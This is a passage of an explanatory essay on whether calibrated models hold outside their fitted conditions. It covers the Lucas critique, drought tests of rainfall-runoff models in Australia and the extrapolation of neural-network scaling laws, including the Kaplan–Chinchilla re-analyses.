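Lucas noted that the estimated relations had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift that followed. This episode is disputed evidence for the theory, because Keynesian economists questioned whether changed expectations caused inflation and unemployment to rise together in the 1970s, and generally looked for other causes.

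Good short-term forecasts do not show that a model's calibration will hold under a new policy either. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and moved the intercepts to match recent errors. Lucas accepted that this works well when parameters drift slowly, but forecast errors can be small over the next few quarters while uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited.

The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment by treating the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year would affect investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit. The ratio is theoretical, and Lucas expected it to be smaller if firms adjust gradually.

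### Whether deeper parameters are stable

The usual remedy is to estimate the parameters behind the line. If β and τ² do not depend on policy, an economist can calculate θ and the new line for any policy that people understand. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it reflects things like how easily producers can store goods and how willing people are to shift work between periods. Lucas also saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with policies that affect total demand. These arguments are plausible, but the essay does not test them, and Lucas conceded that technological change can also make parameters drift.

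In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas and Sargent's remedy is itself vulnerable to the logic of the Lucas critique. Grossman proposed modelling policy as the result of choices.

Hydrologists have also tested whether parameters meant to describe only soil and vegetation vary with climate. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) summarise several such tests in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*. In one, on nine catchments, climate strongly influenced land surface model parameters that should in principle have depended only on the site. In another, on 273 Austrian catchments, parameters for snow and soil moisture varied with air temperature and evaporation. These findings show that a physical interpretation doesn't guarantee that a parameter is stable, though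 they don't show that economic parameters drift.

### Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones

A catchment is the area of land that drains into a river at a given point. A conceptual rainfall–runoff model represents it as a few connected stores of water. In GR4J, a widely used example, rain fills a soil store, evaporation removes part of the water, and the rest reaches the river after a delay, partly through a second store. Another term accounts for groundwater crossing the catchment's boundary. The modeller sets the four parameters so that the simulated flow matches the measured flow.

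Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a set of tests that become harder as the model's task becomes harder. In the simplest, the split-sample test, the modeller calibrates on one period and tests on another. For predictions under a different climate, Klemeš recommended the differential split-sample test, in which the modeller calibrates on wet years and tests on dry ones, then does the reverse. Klemeš described passing the tests in full as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be adequate.

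The harder test does not always produce much worse scores. In *Crash tests for hydrological models*, Andréassian and colleagues (2009) applied both tests to GR4J in 600 French catchments. They scored the model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The median was 0.80 in the ordinary test and 0.79 in the differential test. The French records may have contained less climatic contrast than the Australian ones, since the climate of southeast Australia is unusually variable.

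Coron and colleagues tested three models, with four to seven parameters each, on 216 catchments in that region. They calibrated each model on every available ten-year period and tested it on every period that did not overlap with it, which gave up to 156 tests per catchment. To isolate the effect of changing the period, they compared each error with the error of the same model calibrated on the test period itself.

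When the calibration and test periods had similar rainfall, the error was typically 18–20% larger than with parameters fitted to the test period. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the increase was about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. The error increased less when the calibration period was drier than the test period. Changes in average temperature or potential evaporation had no comparable effect on this measure.

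Models calibrated on wetter periods overestimated total flow in drier ones, and models calibrated on drier periods underestimated it in wetter ones. The typical error was about 20% when average rainfall differed by 10–20% and potential evaporation by 1–2% between the two periods.

The effect varied greatly between catchments. Simulations from wet and dry calibrations were almost the same on the Rose River but far apart on Pranjip Creek, where their order closely followed the difference in climate. Coron and colleagues could not relate the strength of the effect to measured properties of the catchments or their climate, although the largest errors occurred where little of the rain reached the river.

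### The Millennium drought

From about 1997 to 2009, southeast Australia had a drought long enough to test what happens when dry years follow one another. In this region, runoff normally falls by two to three times the percentage fall in rainfall. Saft, Western and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of multiyear drought on the annual rainfall-runoff relationship*, examined whether it fell further than that. They fitted

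Q = a₀ + a₁I + a₂P + e

where Q is annual runoff, transformed to make the relation roughly linear, P is annual rainfall and e is the remaining error. I is 1 in the years of the drought and 0 otherwise, so a₁ measures any shift of the line.

Across 139 catchments, there were 158 dry periods of at least seven years, most of them in the Millennium drought. The line relating rainfall to runoff shifted significantly in 73 of these periods, or 54 after correcting for the number of tests. In 68 of the 73 shifts, the same rainfall produced less runoff. Where the shift was significant in the Millennium drought, runoff at a typical drought rainfall was most often 30–70% lower than expected.

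Saft, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Bias in streamflow projections due to climate-induced shifts in catchment response*, then tested six models with 4 to 18 parameters on 124 of these catchments. They calibrated the models on the whole record except the drought. The calibration data usually covered a period several times longer than the drought and included shorter dry spells.

| | Catchments without a shift | Catchments with a significant shift |
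|---|---|---|
| Average error in total flow | Under +10% | About +93% |
| Average efficiency | Close to 0.6 | Below 0 |

In the second group, the average error of individual models ranged from about +36% to +140%. In most of these catchments, the true flow was lower than in any of the six simulations, so the spread between models greatly understated the uncertainty.

Part of this contrast follows from how Saft and colleagues sorted the catchments. They identified a shift by unusually low runoff during the drought, which a model calibrated on earlier years would naturally overestimate. Nobody could have sorted the catchments this way in advance. Still, the rainfall deficit and the length of the drought did not differ significantly between the groups, so low rainfall alone does not explain the failure.

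### Groundwater as a missing slow process

Groundwater is a leading candidate explanation. It can keep a river flowing through a single dry year, but a long drought lowers the water table and can eventually disconnect it from the river bed.

An imaginary catchment shows how large the effect could be. In a normal year, 800 millimetres of rain falls, and the river receives 60 millimetres directly from storms and 60 from groundwater. The groundwater store holds 600 millimetres, releases a tenth of its contents each year and normally gains as much as it loses. In a dry year with 640 millimetres of rain, the river receives 28 millimetres directly from storms and the store gains only 10.

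If the dry year is an isolated one, the river receives 60 millimetres of groundwater, for a total of 88. In the tenth dry year in a row, the store is down to 294 millimetres and the river's total is only 57. A model without the store, calibrated on normal years and isolated dry ones, would predict 88 millimetres in both cases, which is more than 50% too high for the tenth year. If normal rain returned in the eleventh year, the river would carry 87 millimetres, but the model would predict 120.

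Some of the tested models have a groundwater store, so the missing feature may be a longer memory rather than groundwater itself. The physical cause of the Australian shifts is also uncertain, and changes in soil and vegetation may contribute.

Campion, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing drivers of hydrological shifts across regions*, found that 129 of 254 catchments in eastern Australia shifted to lower runoff. Only 45 of those 129 had recovered by the end of their records, although the climate there had returned to near normal after the drought. In Western Australia, where the dry climate has persisted, 34 of 54 catchments shifted and 3 recovered.

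Shifts in the east were more common in catchments with less forest, but in the west they were more common where forest remained. A rule learned in the east for identifying vulnerable catchments would therefore have failed in the west. Campion and colleagues suggest that the history of land clearing explains the difference. Farmers cleared western land mainly in the mid-1900s, and the clearing may still have been raising groundwater there, which would have offset the effect of the drier climate.

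Better equations can improve predictions in some dry conditions. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) compares a new process-based model, CaRT⁺, with older conceptual models and a neural network with a memory. In dry test years, mostly 2018 and 2019, the older models predicted 1.5 to 2.5 times the observed flow in the median Australian catchment. In rivers that regularly dry up, they also underestimated the share of days without flow by 24 to 43 percentage points, compared with 5 for CaRT⁺ and 4 for the neural network. Much of the older models' failure to reproduce dry rivers therefore seems to come from errors in their structure rather than from an unavoidable limit on prediction.

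### People who respond and stores that empty

The simple economic and rainfall models each omit a quantity that hardly changed during calibration. Expected inflation stayed at 2% and groundwater stayed near its normal level, so each model's fitted constant included the effect of the omitted quantity and became wrong when that quantity changed.

Groundwater responds to past rainfall, whatever anyone predicts, so a hydrologist can measure it in wells or calculate it from the weather record. Expectations can change as soon as a government announces a policy, before inflation does. They also depend on whether people believe the announcement and how long they think the policy will last. Lucas therefore thought that economists could predict the effects of stable, well-understood rules, but not those of arbitrary policies that people cannot anticipate. An economist's advice can also cause the policy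 change that makes the model wrong.

### Choosing how to split the data

A random split puts wet and dry years in both the calibration and test data. Errors in the model's response to rainfall can then go unnoticed, because overestimates in dry years and underestimates in wet years partly cancel in the total flow. Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones, or the reverse, separates these errors and shows their direction.

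Some modellers deliberately make the calibration and test data similar. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) assigns the wettest and driest years of a 20-year record to calibration and the next most extreme pair to testing. This allows a fair comparison between models under familiar conditions, but no test year can be wetter than the wettest calibration year or drier than the driest.

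Scoring dry and wet years separately is a partial remedy. In *EvoBench* (2026), which calibrates on data up to 2010 and tests on 2011–2022, every model did worse in dry years than in wet ones. A transformer, a type of neural network, had the largest gap, with an efficiency of 0.55 in wet years and 0.41 in dry ones. These scores are not perfectly comparable, because efficiency also depends on how much the observed flow varies in each group of years.

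The record also has to be split by the condition that matters. In the imaginary catchment, a test on isolated dry years would miss the error, which appears only after several dry years in a row. In Lucas's economy, no split of the old record would expose the problem, since expected inflation was 2% throughout. An economist would need data from another period or country with a different policy. Lucas had earlier used international data to test whether the slope changes as the theory predicts.

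## Scaling laws tested on larger training runs

Unlike economists and hydrologists, AI developers can create new test conditions by training a larger network, if they can afford it. The simplified model in these tests is a scaling law that predicts the network's final loss.

### The loss formula

Two quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that the network processes. Together they determine the compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For the most common type of language model,

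C ≈ 6ND

A network with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

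The table applies these values to two networks from the same laboratory, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took similar amounts of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

According to the formula, Gopher was too large for its training data. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to make models larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. That result supports the formula's ranking of the two designs, which is easier to get right than the exact loss.

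If N and D always grow in the best proportion, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L(C) = E + kC^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With these exponents γ is about 0.15, so ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

### Fitting the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues calibrated their scaling law on a grid of small runs, training over 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For part of the grid, they chose nine compute budgets and trained networks of different sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more data. If size and data had always grown together, the fit could not have separated their effects.

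The runs also have to be comparable. During training, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) normally falls on a planned schedule. A schedule planned for a much longer run leaves the learning rate too high when training stops. Hoffmann and colleagues found that schedules more than 25% too long clearly harmed results, so researchers can't use the loss midway through a long run as the loss for a short one. Lourie and colleagues found that letting the learning rate fall reduced their law's squared error on larger networks by 98%.

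Careless tuning can distort the shape of the curve as well as its level, because small networks are harder to tune. In the experiments by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of the settings tried at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning therefore tends to raise the loss of small runs more than that of large ones, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

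Next, a computer searches for the five constants that minimise

Σᵢ Huber(log L(Nᵢ, Dᵢ) − log Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i. The Huber function limits the influence of outliers. For an error r it equals r²/2 when r is no larger than a threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond that, so large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1% in the loss. With larger values, the formula followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. They started the search from 4,500 combinations of constants, because a single search can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

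To make a forecast, the researcher puts the planned N and D into the fitted formula. Such forecasts call for caution because Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve of best loss against compute bent slightly, so projections from very small networks differed from those from larger ones.

### How an unknown floor affects a forecast

Suppose a researcher has runs with relative compute c between 1 and 100, and two formulas that fit them:

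L = 1.5 + 1.5c^(−0.10)

L = 3.0c^(−0.0443)

One has a floor of 1.5 and the other has no floor at all.

| Relative compute | Loss with a floor of 1.5 | Loss with no floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.71 | +0.7% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.21 | −1.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 1.99 | −4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.63 | −13.3% |

The formulas differ by less than 1% throughout the fitted range, so a little noise or imperfect tuning would make them indistinguishable. One formula has no floor, and its smaller exponent compensates for this within the fitted range but not at larger scales. At c = 10,000 the formulas differ by 5%, so one run there would probably be more useful than many more runs below 100.

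A small error in the exponent alone changes the forecast less. Suppose the floor is known to be 1.5 and the researcher estimates the exponent as 0.095 instead of 0.10, with the curve still correct at c = 10. The predicted loss is then wrong by less than 0.6% throughout the fitted range, and at c = 1,000,000 it is 1.90 instead of 1.88. The predicted loss above the floor is (c/10)^0.005 times the true value, so it is 1% too high at c = 100 and 6% too high at c = 1,000,000.

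*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the same two effects. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data, and estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the other constants. The floor caused most of the disagreement between the fits by Lourie and colleagues.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the formula with a floor, reducing the loss by 1% at c = 1,000,000 takes two thirds more compute. A forecast accurate to within 1% may therefore be good enough to check that a run is working properly, but too rough to choose between two similar designs.

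### Forecasts that held

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a compute-only law with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the example above, extrapolating by the same factor, from 100 to 1,000,000, gives a 13% error when the floor is wrong. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on the company's own code, which was not in the training set. It reported that the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and published a plot, but gave no numerical error. This was a real forecast far outside the fitted range, but it is one result that a company chose to publish about its own system.

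In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with D counting jets instead of tokens, to 136 points, the largest of which used 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then did five larger training runs.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
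|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

Because the loss changes slowly in this problem, these errors should be compared with those of a simple baseline. The fitted constants give a loss of about 0.84 for the best possible run at the largest fitted budget. A forecast that repeated this number for all five runs would have been 6–10% too high, so the law predicted most of the actual improvement. It did less well at distinguishing the five runs from one another, because their measured losses span only 3.5% and the largest error is about a fifth of that.

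The large runs also went less far beyond the fitted range in data than in compute. Each processed about 3 billion jets, three times the maximum in the fit. The corpus contains only about 1 billion jets, so each run went through it roughly 2.8 times. Uslu and colleagues measured the loss on the training jets, and a network can do better on examples it has seen before, so this repetition may have lowered the measured losses.

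The fit was consistent with any floor from 0 to about 0.2, and Uslu and colleagues used a value near zero. A curve with a floor of 0.2 that matched theirs in level and slope in the middle of the fitted data would differ from it by less than 1% at 3 billion jets but by about 5% at a trillion. The successful test is therefore little evidence of which curve is right for much larger numbers of jets.

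*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a shorter extrapolation for a language model design that adds parameters during training. In small runs, the design's loss fell faster with compute than that of a standard design. The test network grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and used eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Its loss was on the predicted curve or slightly below it.

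### What the successful forecasts held fixed

A fitted law holds for one combination of architecture, data and optimiser. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) write that the fitted constants also depend on the learning-rate schedule, the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update to the model's weights) and the method of choosing hyperparameters.

The successful forecasts kept most of these choices the same. OpenAI trained its small networks with "the same methodology" as GPT-4, and developed its infrastructure and optimisation methods to behave predictably across scales. It did not publish the architecture, data or training method, so outsiders can't check exactly what stayed constant. The growing language model used one design and one rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

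Uslu and colleagues used the same corpus, optimiser and shape of learning-rate schedule throughout. They also kept the ratio of the network's width to its depth near 100, so that larger networks were scaled-up versions of smaller ones. Two things changed besides scale: the batch size rose from 512 to 16,384 jets, and the large runs repeated their data while the small ones did not. The forecast still held, which is some evidence that the law is robust to both changes in this problem. But if the two changes had opposite effects on the loss, the resulting errors could have partly cancelled.

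### Longer gaps and different batch sizes

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the formula on data from the original study by Hoffmann and colleagues. When they fitted it to all the runs grouped by compute budget, it described them well, including the largest. They then fitted it only to low-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. These predictions were noticeably worse, and they deteriorated further as the gap in compute grew. The good fit to the complete dataset was therefore a poor guide to how well the formula could predict the largest runs from smaller ones.

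The formula also leaves out batch size, although batch size affects the loss. Li and Maddison's alternative represents training as a series of noisy steps towards the bottom of a many-dimensional bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Its predicted loss is the sum of four parts: a floor, an error from limited model size, an error from unfinished training, and an error from noise. The noise in each step shrinks as the batch grows. In their experiments, on networks of up to 2 billion parameters, this model predicted losses better than the standard formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. It could also predict the effect of changing the batch size with N and D fixed.

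### The balance between data and size

The standard formula adds the size term and the data term. This implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the effect directly from a large public set of training runs and found that extra data helped larger networks more. Their alternative adds one constant, k:

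L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the standard formula when k is 1, but the two terms interact when k is below 1. For example, if k is 0.5 and the data term falls from 1 to 0, the loss falls by 0.27 when the size term is 3, but by 0.41 when the size term is 1, as it might be for a larger network.

To compare the formulas, Videau and colleagues sorted the public runs into 14 groups by the ratio of training tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in total, and fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs. They also fitted a separate compute-only law to each group. The table gives the average percentage error on the held-out runs.

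| Tokens per parameter | Standard formula | Formula with k | Separate law for each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8–7 (little data for the size) | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| 10–40 (near the best balance) | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| 56–158 (much data for the size) | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |
| All 14 groups | 2.34% | 0.60% | 0.99% |

The standard formula was least accurate near the best balance of parameters and data, where developers would most want to use it. A likely reason is that the largest balanced runs have many parameters and a lot of data, and the interaction the formula omits matters most when both are large. The separate laws did well there. A developer who plans to keep one ratio at every scale can therefore avoid much of the problem by fitting a law to compute alone, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but that law gives no guidance about other ratios.

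The fit inside the grid gave little indication of the errors outside it. On the public runs and on a second set that Videau and colleagues trained, the standard formula explained over 99% of the variation in randomly held-out runs within the fitted range. On runs beyond that range in both size and data, its average error was 2.5% for the public set and 5.2% for their own.

The new formula reduced the average error to 0.7% over three runs from their own set, but only to 2.3% over seven runs from the public set. With so few runs, the evidence that the interaction helps far outside the grid is still weak. On Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements and on a set of runs trained on code, k was closer to 1 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

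The choice of formula also changed the estimated floor, E, which for the public set was 0.45 with the standard formula and 0.03 with the new one. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true floor is close to zero. A lower k makes the predicted loss flatten more slowly, so k and E can offset each other, and none of the runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off. This uncertainty also affects practical advice, since at ten times the compute of the public runs, the two formulas lead to recommended token-to-parameter ratios that differ by about a factor of ten.

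### Training more than once on the same data

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that processed each token only once, so D is both the amount of data available and the amount of training. The two differ when a developer runs out of new text and repeats the old, but the formula gives the same prediction for a trillion different tokens as for 100 billion tokens read ten times.

Bryant and Liu replace D with two quantities, the number of different examples D and the total number processed T. Their formula is

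L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

where L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing. The last term of h represents overfitting. It grows with the size of the network and shrinks as the number of different examples rises, so for any fixed dataset there is a size beyond which a larger network does worse. In their experiments with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters. Under the standard formula a larger network is always better.

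They then fitted both formulas, and several others, to runs that used less compute and predicted the results of those that used the most. The standard formula's typical error was about 2% on the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, but about 9% on a published set of language models trained on repeated text. On Bryant and Liu's own four experiments, which all repeated their data, its errors were roughly 15–35%. Its error was also about 10% on one set of runs that used their data only once, so repetition does not explain all of the large errors. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered extrapolation in both compute and data.

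Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, instead estimated how much a repeated token is worth. They write the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η is their value compared with new ones. The value starts near 1 and falls with each pass, so the total benefit of repetition has a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for larger networks and for those that already have more data per parameter.

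Their fitted constants imply that a researcher who measured the value of repeating data only on a small network, and assumed that it stayed constant, could overestimate it for a larger one. With 20 different tokens per parameter, 15 extra passes over the data are worth about 10 new datasets of the same size for a network with 14 million parameters. For one with 600 million parameters, they are worth about 4, and further passes add almost nothing.

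Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to networks of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict results for networks of 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the fitted runs, which they describe as a clean transfer across scales. The test was broad, with up to 64 passes over the data. But an 8% error is large compared with the errors of the single-pass forecasts, and it would obscure many differences that developers care about.

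The jet forecast succeeded even though training made 2.8 passes over the dataset, partly because the loss in that problem depends weakly on the amount of data. With Uslu and colleagues' data exponent of 0.059, treating repeated jets as worthless would raise the predicted losses by about 6%, which the results clearly contradict. Treating them as 80% as useful as new jets would raise the predictions by only about 0.8%. That is close to the largest error in the table, so the experiment could not reliably detect whether repeated jets are moderately less useful than new ones.

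### Learning rates that leave the straight line

Loss forecasts assume that the large run will be well tuned. Developers can rarely try many learning rates at full size, so they extrapolate the learning rate too. Metz shows how the two extrapolations interact in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*. Metz chose a learning rate on small image classifiers and kept it fixed while making the networks wider. The loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes as the width grew more than a hundredfold. At a width a little more than ten times the largest of these, the loss was far worse than the line predicted.

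Metz then trained networks of 12 sizes at 12 learning rates each, with three runs per combination. The best learning rate fell as the networks grew. With a smaller rate, the large network came close to its original forecast. The curve for well-tuned networks had continued roughly as expected, but the fixed learning rate had become unsuitable, and the straight-line fit gave no sign of where this would happen.

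The usual remedy is a second scaling law, for the best learning rate η*:

log η* = a log D + b log N + c

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on language models with 22 million to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. The rule worked over short ranges, but the best learning rate curved upwards at larger scales, so extrapolating from small runs gave values that were too low.

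The largest network was trained on 100 billion tokens. When the calibration runs used only 13% of the final run's compute, the learning rate predicted from them left the loss 0.0066 too high. Making up this small difference would have taken 17% more compute. When the calibration runs used 38%, it would have taken only 1.2% more, because those runs were closer to the target.

Yang and colleagues reduced the penalty at the 13% budget from 17% to 1.2% by extrapolating the effective learning rate instead. This measures how far each step changes the direction of the network's weights, ignoring changes in their overall size, and it followed a straight line more closely. Their explanation is that the overall size of the weights takes time to settle, and takes longer when the learning rate is low. Long runs of large networks work best with low learning rates, so they need a somewhat higher rate than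 the rule predicts to shorten this early phase.

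## Why scaling studies disagreed: re-analyses and surveys

Unsuitable settings in small training runs also help explain the best-known disagreement between scaling studies, over how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers to train very large networks on a relatively modest amount of data and to stop well before the loss levelled off. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing network size and data at about the same rate.

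Both teams recommended increasing the number of parameters N in proportion to a power of the compute, C^a. Because C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of tokens, D should then grow in proportion to C^(1−a).

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters, a | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Exponent for tokens, 1 − a | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Parameters, after a hundredfold increase in compute | 29 times as many | 10 times as many |
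| Tokens, after the same increase | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens per parameter | Falls to about an eighth | Unchanged |

Developers at first followed the earlier advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both large language models, were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the later advice improved models as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 at GPT-2's size and by four at PaLM's.

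Later re-analyses found that Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was wrong even for networks of the sizes they had trained, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The error therefore did not come only from extrapolating to larger networks.

### Parameters missing from the count

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. These lists form the embedding, and Kaplan and colleagues left them out when they counted parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to this choice. The embedding grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. From the designs that Hoffmann and colleagues had listed, Pearce and Song estimated

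total parameters = N + 47,491 N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding. The embedding makes up 83% of the total when N is 1 million, about half when N is 10 million, and under 5% when N is 1 billion.

The omission changes the exponent because the loss depends on the total parameter count. In the standard formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). For a very small network, the total is nearly proportional to N^(1/3), so the size term in the loss shrinks as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, replacing α with α/3 raises a from 0.51 to 0.76.

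The relation between N and compute is therefore a curve, and a power law fitted to its lower part is too steep. Pearce and Song used the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate 20 network sizes across the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimates of the formula's constants they used. They also trained five tiny networks, each with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters including the embedding. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embedding parameters counted and 0.74 without them.

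Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested which counting errors matter. The network sizes reported by Hoffmann and colleagues differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula for the same designs, but refitting with either set still led to about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the sizes on purpose. Multiplying them all by the same factor hardly affected the exponent α, because the constant A absorbed the change. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, up to about 40 million, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. A fixed number changes the size of a small network proportionally more than that of a large one, so it bends the curve much as leaving out the embedding parameters does.

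### Small networks that trained badly

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested another cause. Kaplan and colleagues used one long learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so the learning rate hardly fell during the shorter ones. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and several others. They trained networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. They started from settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and corrected one thing at a time.

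| Settings | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to those of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

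The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a lot of computation in a small network, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't count it, perhaps because their last layer shared its parameters with the embedding. Counting it is therefore closely related to Pearce and Song's correction.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it about 1.6 billion tokens long for every network. Many of the small runs would ideally have ended before the warmup did, so they needed extra data to get through it. The best small networks therefore seemed to need a lot of data, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues instead used one warmup token per parameter.

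The batches were also too large for small networks, which completed only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this, and their well-known exponent of 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size. Without the adjustment, it was 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer out of the compute count, they obtained 0.72.

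Both re-analyses found that the counting error mattered most and that learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent. They differ on how much other causes explain, since Pearce and Song reached 0.74 without any warmup error. Pearce and Song's simulation included networks with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, which probably makes the counting error look larger. The contributions in the table also depend on the order in which Porian and colleagues made the corrections.

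After tuning, a formula with a floor described the best losses and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly when they fitted it to the less carefully tuned runs. They tested the tuned law on a 901-million-parameter network, at about three times the highest compute budget in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

Porian and colleagues also extrapolated the best network size to Chinchilla's compute, more than 20,000 times their largest budget, and came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen that size with their own scaling law, so the result shows only that two extrapolations agree. Nobody has measured the true optimum at that scale by training many networks. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, although they think the effect is small.

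### An error in the Chinchilla fit

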